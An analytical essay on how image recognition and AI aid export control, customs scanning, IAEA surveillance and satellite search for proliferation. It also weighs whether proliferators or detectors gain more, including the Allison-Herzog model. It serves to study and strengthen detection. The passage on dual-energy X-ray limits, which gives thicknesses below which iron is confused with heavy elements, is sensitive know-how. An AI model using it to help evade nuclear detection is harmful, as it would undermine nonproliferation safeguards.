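Nelson notes that only 2.7% of US exports by value went out under a government licence in 2018. On data with that mix, a model could be about 97% accurate by labelling everything "not controlled". Training on equal numbers of controlled and uncontrolled examples helps with this, but the model will then overestimate how likely a real shipment is to be controlled, unless someone corrects its scores for the true mix.

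The idea is sensible, but Nelson calls it a theoretical exercise and reports no test. The method uses no images. It relies on controlled goods having a recognisable profile, typically small quantities at high prices, and the model learns that profile from exporters who declared their goods properly. A careless exporter's shipment will probably fit that profile, but a smuggler's may not, because someone willing to misstate the product can misstate its value too. I therefore expect the method to work better for finding firms that need advice about licences, which Nelson calls outreach, than for catching proliferators.

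### South Korea's system

South Korea comes closest to using image recognition in official export control. In 2009 it won contracts to build four power reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a research reactor in Jordan. Exporting a nuclear plant means exporting thousands of technical documents, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) had too few specialists to review them. According to *Learning from South Korea* (Stanley-Lockman, 2018), KINAC began work in 2012 on what became the Intelligent Export Control Review System.

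Part of the system finds earlier cases that resemble a new application, so that reviewers treat similar documents alike. According to *Study on Efficiency Improvement of Strategic Item Classification Through Intelligent System* (Yang, Yoon and Shin, 2017), reviewers could previously search only by file name. The new search covers the text and images in 16,000 documents and takes about three minutes.

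For text, it gives each keyword a weight known as TF-IDF. In its usual form this is

weight = (frequency in this document) × log(*N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in all 16,000 documents gets a weight of zero, since log(1) = 0, while one that appears in only 16 counts heavily. For black-and-white images such as design drawings, the system records the directions of the edges in each part of the picture. For colour images it uses a neural network. In both cases it then retrieves the stored images with the most similar numbers, much as a shopping site does.

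Because the pictures come from licence paperwork, the image search can't reveal a sale that nobody declared, but it can make decisions on licence applications faster and more consistent. The team reports search times, and estimates that another part of the system, which drafts review reports, cuts writing time by at least 30%. The team gives no figures on how often the image search finds the right earlier case, or on whether it finds cases that the text search misses.

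KINAC also designed a tool for police, soldiers and customs officers who come across unfamiliar equipment. They would photograph the item, and the software would compare its appearance and any visible text with a database. Shin, Yang and Yoon (2017) describe only a concept in *Identification System Concept Design for Illegal Transfer of Strategic Items*. They had chosen a method for the text but not for the images. They also had trouble finding pictures of nuclear items and expected to need photographs from manufacturers.

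*Development of Export License Review System for Strategic Trade Control* (Yoon, Yang and Shin, 2017) reports that the licence-review part did go into practical use. It helps reviewers check the paperwork, the recipient and the importing country, mainly by providing trade records, treaty memberships and lists of refused buyers. Reviewers had to update this information by hand.

Later publications suggest that the work has continued mainly with text and data. *A Study on the Establishment of an Integrated System* (Kim and Yang) describes a licensing system, already in operation, that KINAC planned to link to one tool that collects nuclear-industry information and another that assesses export risk. Sangjun Lee of KINAC describes software that gathers information about the industry and people barred from receiving exports. *A Study on Development of Deep-Learning Based Strategic Item Classification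 System* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, reports preliminary tests of neural networks that classify items from documents. None of these accounts mentions image retrieval, so it is unclear whether reviewers still use it. No detection results for the image component appear to be public.

### What officials and marketplaces were using in 2025 and 2026

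In early 2025, Japan's trade ministry tested a generative AI model on scanned images of paperwork. The model's task was to check that an application matched its attachments, which come in many languages and layouts. Officials there spend much of their time doing this by eye. *令和6年度重要技術総合管理事業(国際約束の履行等に係る貿易管理等におけるAI技術効果検証調査)* (2025), NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting's report on the trial, lists 455 checks, 243 of which tested whether two entries agreed.

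The model could do the job when it had detailed instructions about which documents to compare and roughly where to look. It misread some crowded or poor-quality pages, and sometimes interpreted the text instead of copying it exactly. Text from one file could also affect how it read the next. The team reduced these problems by adding warnings to the instructions and splitting up the work. Silently "correcting" a document is a serious error in export control, because a small discrepancy may be what the official is looking for.

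South Korean exporters can check for themselves whether their goods need a licence, using a keyword search and a series of questions described in 무역안보관리원's March 2026 manual, *자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026). The country's customs service began developing an AI risk system for express parcels and international mail in May 2025 and planned to put it into full use in 2026, according to Financial News' *Korea Customs Service to Block Illegal Overseas Direct Purchases with AI* (2025). That system targets illegal goods that people in South Korea buy from abroad, not dual-use exports.

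Other recent work also relies on words and numbers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to assess descriptions of British research projects against the UK control list. After reviewing more than 1,400 outputs, the paper concluded that such models can support early screening but need carefully structured instructions and human oversight. The industry body ITFA (2025) suggests that banks that finance trade train a model on past descriptions of goods to predict which new transactions need closer investigation. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) used trade data to predict nuclear proliferation risk. Some of the most informative customs codes covered pumps, plastic pipes and steel bars, which are too common to justify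 stopping a shipment on their own.

Marketplaces publish little about how they screen for dual-use goods. In 2014, Project Alpha at King's College London advised them to check sellers against sanctions lists and listings against the names of controlled materials and brands, both of which are text searches. Williams reported in eeNews Europe that, in the recent drone case, Alibaba removed the listings and suspended the sellers only after receiving an alert. If Alibaba was already checking images for military goods, those checks didn't catch these listings in time.

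### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a detector with impressive test scores can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a marketplace with 1,000,000 listings, of which 100 are illicit. A detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

precision = 95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

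About one alert in 527 is right. Checking every alert for five minutes would take one person roughly 4,170 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could raise only 95 false ones among the 999,900 harmless listings, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500.

Better image recognition alone would still leave too many false alarms. Suppose the 100 illicit listings are all for types of equipment that also appear in 4,900 legitimate listings. A recogniser that identified every type of equipment correctly would flag all 5,000 listings, giving a precision of only 2%.

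The C4ADS model for finding known companies wrongly flagged 2 of about 6,135 other shipments, or roughly 0.03%. At that rate, and with the same 95% recall, precision in the example would be about 23%. But recognising a listed company under a misspelt name is much easier than recognising an illicit sale by an unknown company.

### How a weak detector can still be useful

An agency can rank the listings by risk and check them in order until it runs out of time. Suppose that 20 of the 100 illicit listings are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. Reviewing those 1,000 at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or just over four hours per real case. A random sample of the same size would contain an average of 0.1 real cases. The agency would miss the other 80 illicit listings, so this method can't certify that a marketplace is free of them, but it could be well worth the money as a source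 of leads.

Combining signals helps too. In terms of odds, each alert multiplies the odds that a listing is illicit by

recall / false-positive rate

which for the detector above is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so one alert leaves them at about 1 to 526. Now suppose there are three such signals, perhaps a mismatch between photograph and description, a suspicious seller and an odd price, and that the system flags a listing only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, it finds about 86 of the 100 illicit listings and raises about 125 false alerts. Precision rises from 0.2% to about 41%.

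The assumption that these signals are independent is generous, because a small dealer in second-hand laboratory equipment may have bad photographs, a thin trading history and strange prices, all for the same innocent reason. The calculation still shows that a picture has to add information the agency doesn't already have. Recognising a distillation column in a listing titled "water tank" does that, while recognising one in a listing titled "distillation column" should hardly change the odds.

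Human review makes false alarms tolerable as long as the early checks are quick and harmless. Looking up a seller takes a few minutes, while holding a crate at a port costs an honest exporter money. A sensible system would therefore use a weak image signal to decide which listings someone reads, and require much stronger evidence before anyone stops a shipment. The reviewers' verdicts can also improve the software, as they did in the C4ADS pilot, where analysts fed their corrections back into the model. Reviewers need enough time to check each alert properly, because someone who has dismissed 500 in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking.

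## How much does it add at borders, in nuclear plants and in satellite images?

The best-documented gain from image recognition is in nuclear plants, where it greatly reduces the amount of surveillance footage inspectors have to review. It has also made it much faster to search satellite images for a known type of site. Neither result shows that anyone found something they would otherwise have missed. Published detection rates for cargo scans are for software working alone, so they don't show whether officers would do better with it.

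### At borders

A cargo scanner sends X-rays through a container to a detector on the far side. Each point in the image shows how much of the beam got through. An officer checks the image for shapes and dense patches that don't fit the declared cargo.

Recognizing an object in an X-ray of a container is harder than in a photograph of a single machine on a dealer's website. X-rays pass through everything in their path, so a pump and the stack of pipes in front of it appear as one overlapping shadow. The contents also vary widely from one container to the next.

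Researchers reported most of the basic results in 2016. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) and *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), a review, give these figures for different tasks:

| Task | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Find a car in a container | 100% | Fewer than 1 in 454 |
| Tell a loaded container from an empty one | 99.3% | 0.7% |
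| Find a small simulated object, equivalent to a litre of water, in an empty container | 90% | 0.5% |
| Find a threat whose image researchers inserted into a real scan | 90% | 0.8% |
| Check that the cargo matches its declared category | 48% | 5% |

The last task is the closest to catching a false declaration, and the software did worst at it. Cars are large and have similar outlines, while "machine parts" can look like almost anything. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) reports that another team sorted scans into 22 categories of cargo and got 51% right. That is much better than the 5% or so expected from guessing, but it is a poor basis for accusing an exporter of lying.

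Scans of real smuggled weapons are rare, so researchers blend X-ray images of threats into scans of ordinary containers, which gives them as many examples as they want. The 90% was therefore measured on the kinds of threat they inserted, in the positions they chose, and a smuggler would choose differently.

The review *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* also describes an approach that needs no examples of threats. The software compares a new scan of a vehicle with an old scan of the same vehicle and marks any changes. According to the review, a change will very rarely be a threat, so false alarms would probably be extremely common.

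At a port that scans 5,000 containers a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% means 40 harmless ones get a closer look every day. Cases of nuclear smuggling are far rarer. Lalor and Danagoulian (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Dual Energy X-ray Scanners*, cite an IAEA count of 320 incidents of theft or trafficking involving nuclear material since 1993, of which 20 involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Those 20 are only the recorded cases, but they average less than one a year worldwide.

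The 2016 figures are now history, and current models would probably do better on most of these tasks.

#### Why a scanner cannot always tell what something is made of

Better software can't recover information that the scanner never recorded. For X-rays of a single energy, the share that gets through a material is

*T* = e^(−*μλ*)

where *μ* measures how strongly the material absorbs or scatters X-rays of that energy, and *λ* is its area density, the mass in the beam's path per square centimetre. If one plate lets half the beam through, two let a quarter through. A single reading can't distinguish a thick piece of a weakly absorbing material from a thin piece of a strongly absorbing one.

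Many scanners therefore use two beams of different energies. The unknowns are the area density and the atomic number *Z*, which identifies the element (26 for iron, 82 for lead, 94 for plutonium). Two readings give two equations:

*T*_high(*λ*, *Z*) = high-energy reading

*T*_low(*λ*, *Z*) = low-energy reading

The software looks for the pair of values that satisfies both. Lalor and Danagoulian show that there is sometimes more than one such pair, even with a perfect scanner and no noise in the readings.

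The reason lies in the three main ways matter removes X-rays from a beam. Compton scattering, in which X-rays bounce off electrons, is the most common at these energies, but it is nearly the same per gram for every element and so does little to distinguish materials. Pair production, in which an X-ray turns into two particles, increases with atomic number and mostly affects the high-energy beam. The method works because a heavy element therefore weakens that beam more than a light one would. But photoelectric absorption, in which an atom completely absorbs the X-ray, increases much more steeply with atomic number and mostly affects the low-energy beam. In very heavy elements, this reduces the contrast between the two beams.

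Plutonium is harder to tell from iron than lead is, although plutonium is further from iron in the periodic table. Thin objects are also hard to identify. With beams of 6 and 4 million electronvolts, a combination in commercial use, the readings for iron match those of some other element up to an area density of 28 grams per square centimetre, or about 3.6 centimetres of solid metal. With beams of 10 and 6 million electronvolts, they match only up to about 1.1 centimetres. Filtering the beam can reduce this ambiguity for iron but doesn't remove it for the heaviest elements.

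The paper's abstract and conclusion differ on how much this limits nuclear detection. According to the abstract, current commercial scanners can't distinguish nuclear materials from various mid-weight cargo. According to the conclusion, a scanner can't identify a particular heavy element, but it can in principle recognise that something belongs to a broad class of heavy materials. If the conclusion is right, scanners are still useful, because an unexpected lump of any heavy metal is a good reason to open a container. The results come from calculations and simulations with simplified beams, and Lalor and Danagoulian call for tests on commercial machines.

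Ports also have radiation monitors, which don't depend on image recognition because they detect what nuclear material emits and don't form a picture. The paper recommends more work on techniques that trigger a signal unique to material usable in a bomb, and these don't depend on image recognition either.

For dual-use equipment such as a distillation column, an officer is unlikely to be able to tell from a scan which steel it is made of. Plain and corrosion-resistant steels consist mostly of iron, chromium and nickel, which have similar atomic numbers (26, 24 and 28), and a scanner can mistake a thin piece of iron for another element. The scan might still show that a crate declared as furniture contains a column.

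### In nuclear plants

Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They can't be in every plant all the time, so they also rely on cameras. In 2021 the IAEA had more than 1,300 running around the clock. Inspectors use the footage to confirm that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the plant.

Most of the footage shows nothing happening. At some plants, inspectors spend several working days reviewing a single month of it, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021). Inspectors have long had software to help, but it only detects motion, so a worker walking past or a flickering lamp can set it off, just as a crane lifting spent fuel can.

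A recognition model can pick out a cask, the large, heavy container in which a crane lifts spent fuel from the cooling pond. Inspectors care about casks because spent fuel contains plutonium. Thomas and colleagues labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five plants and trained a detector on about 1,900 of them. On the other 475, it scored 92.9% for mean average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall. A detector that found every cask and raised no false alarms would score 100%.

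The test images were a random sample from the same collection as the training images, so the detector had probably trained on other images from the same cameras. In the wildlife study discussed earlier, that kind of test hid a large drop in performance on unfamiliar pictures. This is a much smaller problem here because an IAEA camera is bolted to a wall and records the same room for years. If the model will only run on that camera, it is fair to test it on that camera's pictures.

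*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the IAEA and for Euratom, the European Union nuclear inspectorate that works alongside it. The tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. It adds a small classifier to a pretrained vision model, and only the classifier has to be trained to recognise relevant images. To reduce labelling, the tool uses active learning, which selects the images whose labels are likely to improve the model most, and label propagation, which extends each label the inspector gives to similar images.

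Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, built the tool and reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it reduced the events needing focused manual review from 700 to 11 over six months. If each event took an inspector two minutes, review would take 22 minutes instead of more than 23 hours. The true saving is smaller, because inspectors also spend time training and validating each model.

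The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still catches "everything that matters", but it gives no miss rate. The claim is hard to establish because relevant events are so few. Suppose that all 11 events were relevant and that a full manual review had confirmed there were no others. A tool that misses 24% of relevant events would still find all 11 about one time in twenty (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05). The validation campaign may have covered many more events, which would make the evidence stronger.

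The IAEA has been building something similar into its own review software. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests, the agency's models were far more accurate than motion detection at finding cask movements in one type of plant. The software flags the events and can fill in part of the inspector's report. It can run on footage that cameras transmit to headquarters. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) proposed this because inspectors might otherwise wait a long time for the results.

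All of these models learn from routine activity, so they might miss a state that diverts material in an unusual container or does something no inspector thought to label. The 2021 team had started testing a model that learns what normal footage looks like and flags departures from it, but described only early results. At a 2025 workshop, summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, experts suggested trying multimodal models for this, since they need few labelled examples. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues have tried such models in a training exercise, processing images overnight so that participants could see the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search the images by typing a description, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the search missed.

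#### A million pictures of uranium containers

The models for fixed cameras have plenty of footage to learn from. Inspectors might also want software that recognises nuclear equipment in other pictures, such as photographs posted online, but images to train it on are scarce. The IAEA keeps its images confidential, and companies and governments also have reasons to keep theirs private.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, tried to make up for this with computer graphics. In *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe Limbo, a collection of a million synthetic images of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the form in which uranium enters and leaves an enrichment plant. These cylinders are common in the civilian industry and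 fairly distinctive, which makes them an easier case than most controlled equipment.

The team varied the lighting, rust, camera angle and arrangement of the cylinders, and placed them in panoramic photographs or a virtual oil refinery. It trained models on the synthetic images alone and tested them on real photographs. After each round, it changed the synthetic images to correct the models' mistakes. Early classifiers mistook other cylindrical objects for uranium containers, so the team added propane tanks, beer kegs and drums. It also added people after dozens of false detections, including one in which a detector labelled a person as a uranium cylinder.

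These fixes weren't enough. A 2023 Sandia National Laboratories poster, *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers*, concludes that the models were "learning the wrong features" and still did worse than they should. Harvey and LeBrun did succeed with a synthetic cluster munition, but its shape is much more distinctive than a cylinder. Newer models might do better, but a million synthetic images don't guarantee good results on real ones.

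### When the model is wrong

Inspectors, customs officers and satellite analysts make the final decision themselves, which is meant to catch the software's mistakes. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people catch such mistakes. Online workers looked at pictures containing ten letter-like shapes and decided whether any was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. In four of the five experiments, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified. The researchers had in fact placed the boxes themselves, without a model, so they could control how often the boxes were wrong and in what way.

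The first two experiments compared 37 people working unaided with 208 people who had the boxes. These are the results for the unaided group and for three of the six accuracy levels in the second experiment:

| Accuracy of the simulated model | People's overall accuracy | Correct when the box marked a wrong shape | Correct when the model missed a T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | – | – |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
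| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

People were good at rejecting a wrong box, because they only had to look inside it, but poor at noticing a missing one, because that meant searching the whole picture. They were less likely to find a T that the model had missed than people working without a model, who found about 74% of the Ts. Matzen and colleagues also found that people accepted more wrong boxes when the model was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate, apparently because they had stopped checking.

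The researchers conclude that even a model that is right half the time helps. That is less certain than it sounds, because the two groups differed in more than the boxes. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited only workers with a special qualification for consistently good work. The other three experiments with boxes used ordinary workers, 1,190 of them in the final analysis, and models that were right at least 70% of the time. With a 70% model, these workers averaged 80% to 91% accuracy depending on the condition, compared with 80% for the unaided group, a gain of 0 to 11 percentage points. With a 90% model they averaged 91% to 95%, which is solid evidence that good models help.

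The result for missed targets is more worrying because it was the better workers who overlooked them. The ordinary workers found only 19% to 51% of the Ts that the model missed. They didn't improve when told to watch for missed Ts, but they did when told that the pictures without a T were the most important to get right, which made them search the unmarked pictures more carefully.

The workers earned two dollars and had little reason to care about the answer, so trained inspectors would presumably do better. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested this with a task closer to inspectors' work in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. People searched real photographs for the curved cooling towers typical of some power stations. The photographs also showed chimneys, windmills and plumes of steam. Some people had help from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time.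 Its correct answers helped a small group of nuclear specialists from Sandia, and its wrong ones didn't make them do worse. Online novices gained more from the correct answers, but when the model was wrong they did worse than novices with no model.

The group of specialists was too small to support a firm conclusion, and Gastelum and colleagues point out that an expert faced with unfamiliar equipment may behave like a novice. In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022), Divis, Howell and colleagues compared a safeguards task with a general search task and found that the effects of machine learning aid differed between the two. They recommend testing each tool in the setting where people will use it.

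The Sandia researchers prefer a model that raises too many alarms to one that misses events, because people can dismiss a false alarm more easily than they can notice a miss. This is sensible advice for a safeguards camera, where a more cautious setting might produce 50 events to review instead of 11. It is much harder to follow at a port or on an online marketplace, where even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than the staff can check.

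These experiments also differ from using a tool to filter footage, because Matzen's participants had every picture in front of them and could, with effort, have found what the model missed. An inspector who reviews only 11 events out of 700 never sees the other 689. One remedy is to check a random sample of the discarded events. If an inspector checked 100 of the 689 and found nothing relevant, up to about 19 of the 689 could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. Checking 300 and finding nothing would lower that limit to about five.

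### In satellite images

An analyst searching satellite images by eye has to scroll across a huge area that contains almost nothing of interest. A model can divide the area into small tiles, score each one and produce a ranked list of places for the analyst to look at.

The classic demonstration is a 2017 study from the University of Missouri. The researchers trained neural networks on known Chinese sites for surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft, and then searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Searching that area by eye took an analyst about 60 hours, while checking the sites the software proposed took an average of 42 minutes. Accuracy was about 90% with either method.

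At those speeds, searching an area the size of China would take about 6,400 hours by eye, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. With the software it would take about 75 hours. The analysts with software were no more accurate than those without it.

These are air-defence sites, not weapons of mass destruction. They were also well suited to image recognition. Many have a distinctive layout, with launch positions arranged around a radar, and they are hard to disguise because the crew needs open ground and a clear view of the sky. There were enough known examples to train on.

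A secret nuclear plant differs in each of these respects. Very few have been found, and a model trained on them learns only what discovered sites look like. Enriching uranium or producing a biological agent also doesn't require a building with a particular shape.

The people running a secret site can also change how it looks in satellite images. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. US officials said in 2008 that Syria had added walls and a false roof that hid the building's resemblance to a reactor in North Korea. The Syrian building also drew its cooling water from a river and had no cooling tower, so a model looking for towers like those in Gastelum's photographs would not have detected it.

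A test on known sites is a poor measure of how well a model finds hidden ones. Suppose a country has ten visible sites of a familiar type and two hidden ones. If a model finds 90% of visible sites and 5% of hidden sites, it will find on average nine of the visible sites and 0.1 of the hidden ones. Its developers can test it only on sites they know about, so they will report a recall of 90%.

Finding nothing in a search, like finding no published cases of proliferators using image recognition, is reassuring only if a real case would probably have been found. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a region contains a secret plant, and the software finds nothing. With the 90% recall from the developers' test, the estimate would fall to about 2.4%. With the true recall of 5% for hidden sites, it would fall only to about 19%.

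American national laboratories described much the same difficulty for nuclear detection in general. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) explains that the signals are faint, the events are rare, and a model will meet conditions that its training data didn't cover. Workshop participants thought that models relying on data alone would fail, and that they should be combined with expert knowledge. For instance, an expert might know that a certain process needs a lot of electricity or water, and look for a power line or pipe that a building's declared use doesn't explain.

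That was in 2021, and models have improved a lot since. An analyst could now give an open-vocabulary detector a description such as "a large windowless building with its own substation". But many warehouses and data centres would match, and the satellite image wouldn't show which one, if any, contained centrifuges. The 2025 IAEA workshop recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery, to test how well models perform under safeguards conditions before relying on them.

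In open-source intelligence (OSINT), analysts work from public information and rarely depend on a picture alone. A satellite image often helps most once they have a lead from a document, a purchase or a defector about where to look. Yanliang Pan's article *Next-Generation OSINT*, published in The Nonproliferation Review, examines how AI is changing this broader monitoring of nuclear and missile programmes.

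Recognition software is more promising for monitoring known sites than for finding unknown ones. Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, and the software only has to flag new construction or unusual traffic. I expect monitoring to bring savings closer to Euratom's than a search would, though clouds, seasons and changing angles make satellite pictures less consistent than those from a fixed camera.

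### Time saved or more found?

| Setting | Work without the software | Time saved? | More found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo scans | Officers read each scan by eye | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cameras in nuclear plants | Inspectors review hundreds of events | Yes, 700 events reduced to 11 | Not shown |
| Satellite search for a known type of site | Analysts scroll through the whole area | Yes, 60 hours reduced to 42 minutes | No, accuracy was about the same |
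| Satellite search for a hidden site | Analysts follow tips and other evidence | Not shown | Not shown |

The two clear gains came where the software had many examples of what it was looking for, people had already been doing the same job by eye, and an expert could check each result quickly. Cargo scans meet these conditions for cars but not for most weapons-related equipment, and a search for a hidden site meets almost none of them.

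Saving time leads to more discoveries when it lets staff examine things they would otherwise have skipped. Inspectors have to review the footage from a nuclear plant anyway, so faster review doesn't reveal more in that footage, though it could free them for other inspections. Satellite analysts can't look at every square kilometre even once. A search that takes minutes instead of days could let them cover land that nobody would otherwise have examined, and it could well turn up sites of a familiar type there.

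## Who gains more, proliferators or those who try to detect them?

A proliferator can start using image recognition today with a phone or a web browser. The authorities adopt new tools more slowly, but they hold trade records, inspection footage and seized equipment that buyers never see. Researchers have not measured how much either advantage is worth. The closest research is about nuclear weapons and new technology in general, and researchers there disagree about whether the gains on both sides will largely cancel out or proliferators' tools may soon improve faster than detection.

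### The argument that little will change

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery expects 3D printing, AI and satellite imaging to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. Montgomery argues that more and more countries have become able to build them, but few have done so, even though earlier waves of useful technology reached many of these countries. Montgomery explains this with the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of "quasi-homeostasis", in which one side's gain prompts a reaction from the other that undoes much of the change.

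The essay divides the spread of a technology into four stages, with obstacles at each.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | Export controls, sabotage, better monitoring |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Complexity, missing tacit knowledge, a weak industrial base |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Poor management, weak motivation, dependence on foreign parts |
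| Stabilisation | Other countries try to contain or reverse the effects | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building measures |

A country that buys a precision machine may never learn to run it, or may reveal its plans while learning. Montgomery therefore proposes judging a technology by its effect after all four stages, not by how easily it spreads.

### What the Khan network gave away

A.Q. Khan's network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. Montgomery chose this case because, if spreading technology ever helps proliferators, it should have helped here. The essay concludes that the network slowed its customers down.

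Khan had stolen the plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler design to use them and then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites the researcher Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the difficult design. Khan said both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how for it.

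The network was also easier to detect because its customers were building centrifuges from the same parts. An agency that learned what one country was buying knew what to look for elsewhere. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 the authorities tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and intercepted it aboard the ship BBC China. Knowing the design later helped to sabotage Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

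Montgomery calls the net effect "a nonproliferation success", which is too generous. North Korea chose a better design from the network and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this has enlarged North Korea's stockpile, though the country's first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Nobody knows how fast any of these countries would have moved without Khan, and the countries behind the two-year average may have differed from Pakistan in other ways. A small average effect can also include a large effect in one country, and one more nuclear-armed state matters a great deal.

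Recognisable parts can also mislead. North Korea's order for aluminium tubes turned out to be a good sign that it planned to build centrifuges. Iraq ordered tubes that raised the same suspicion, but they were for rocket motors. An image classifier that recognised such tubes perfectly might have flagged both orders.

### The argument that proliferators may pull ahead

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, build a model of the race between hiding and detection. *P*(*t*) is a score for proliferators' ability to avoid detection in year *t*, and *D*(*t*) is a score for the world's ability to detect them. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

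RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

Allison and Herzog set *P*(0) at 20 and *D*(0) at 50, so the index starts at −30. These values reflect a common view that detection is ahead today, rather than measurements. The authors call the index a heuristic for thinking through policy choices, not a forecast.

They expect commercial competition to improve proliferators' tools smoothly, so *P* follows an S-shaped curve:

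*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *g* sets the speed of growth, and the ceiling of 120 represents limits that better software can't remove, such as the supply of nuclear material. Detection improves in steps because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. For instance, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for inspectors. In the basic version, *D* rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. In a "moonshot" version, governments invest much more, and *D* rises by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 in each of years 3 and 6.

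The model assumes one attempt at a secret weapons programme every twenty years on average. One justification is that about ten countries have the technical knowledge, and each might have a 0.5% chance of starting in a given year. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the index but never falls below 10%:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*κ* × RAI))

The constant *κ* is 0.4 in the basic version and 0.6 in the moonshot. If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*).

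| Scenario and doubling time for proliferators' tools | Detection programme | When *P* overtakes *D* | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 36 months | Basic | 6.3 years | 16% |
| Limited AI, 36 months | Moonshot | 10.3 years | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | Basic | 4.4 years | 23% |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | Moonshot | 7.2 years | 12% |
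| Transformative AI, 7 months | Basic | 1.1 years | 33% |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | Moonshot | 1.4 years | 32% |

Allison and Herzog report the chances and the first overtaking time, and the other times follow from their formulas.

They also run a version in which a large lead prompts more countries to try, with attempts rising to as much as four times their starting rate. The results don't change in the Limited scenario. In the Disruptive one, the chance rises to 30% with basic detection and stays at 12% with the moonshot. In the Transformative one, it rises to 76% with basic detection and 59% with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain moderate progress in proliferators' tools. If progress is very fast, they expect restricting the tools and reducing countries' reasons for wanting the bomb to help more.

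#### Where the results come from

The chance of detection falls steeply around the point where *P* overtakes *D*. In the basic version, fewer than 2% of attempts escape when detectors are 10 points ahead, and about 88% escape when proliferators are 10 points ahead. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore close to

*R* ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × (years left in the decade after *P* overtakes *D*)

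For Transformative AI with basic detection, this gives 0.045 × 8.9 ≈ 0.40, which matches the published figure. The moonshot barely helps in that scenario because it delays the overtaking by only about four months.

The assumptions also make proliferators eventually win in every scenario, because *P* rises toward 120 while *D* stops at 59 or 82. With Limited AI and the moonshot, *P* overtakes *D* about four months after the ten-year window closes, so the near-zero risk depends on where the window ends. Further upgrades could keep detection ahead for longer, but the model doesn't include any.

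The starting point, on the other hand, overstates how well detection works. At an index of −30, fewer than one attempt in 100,000 escapes detection under the formula. Allison and Herzog chose *κ* to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, and they note that inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

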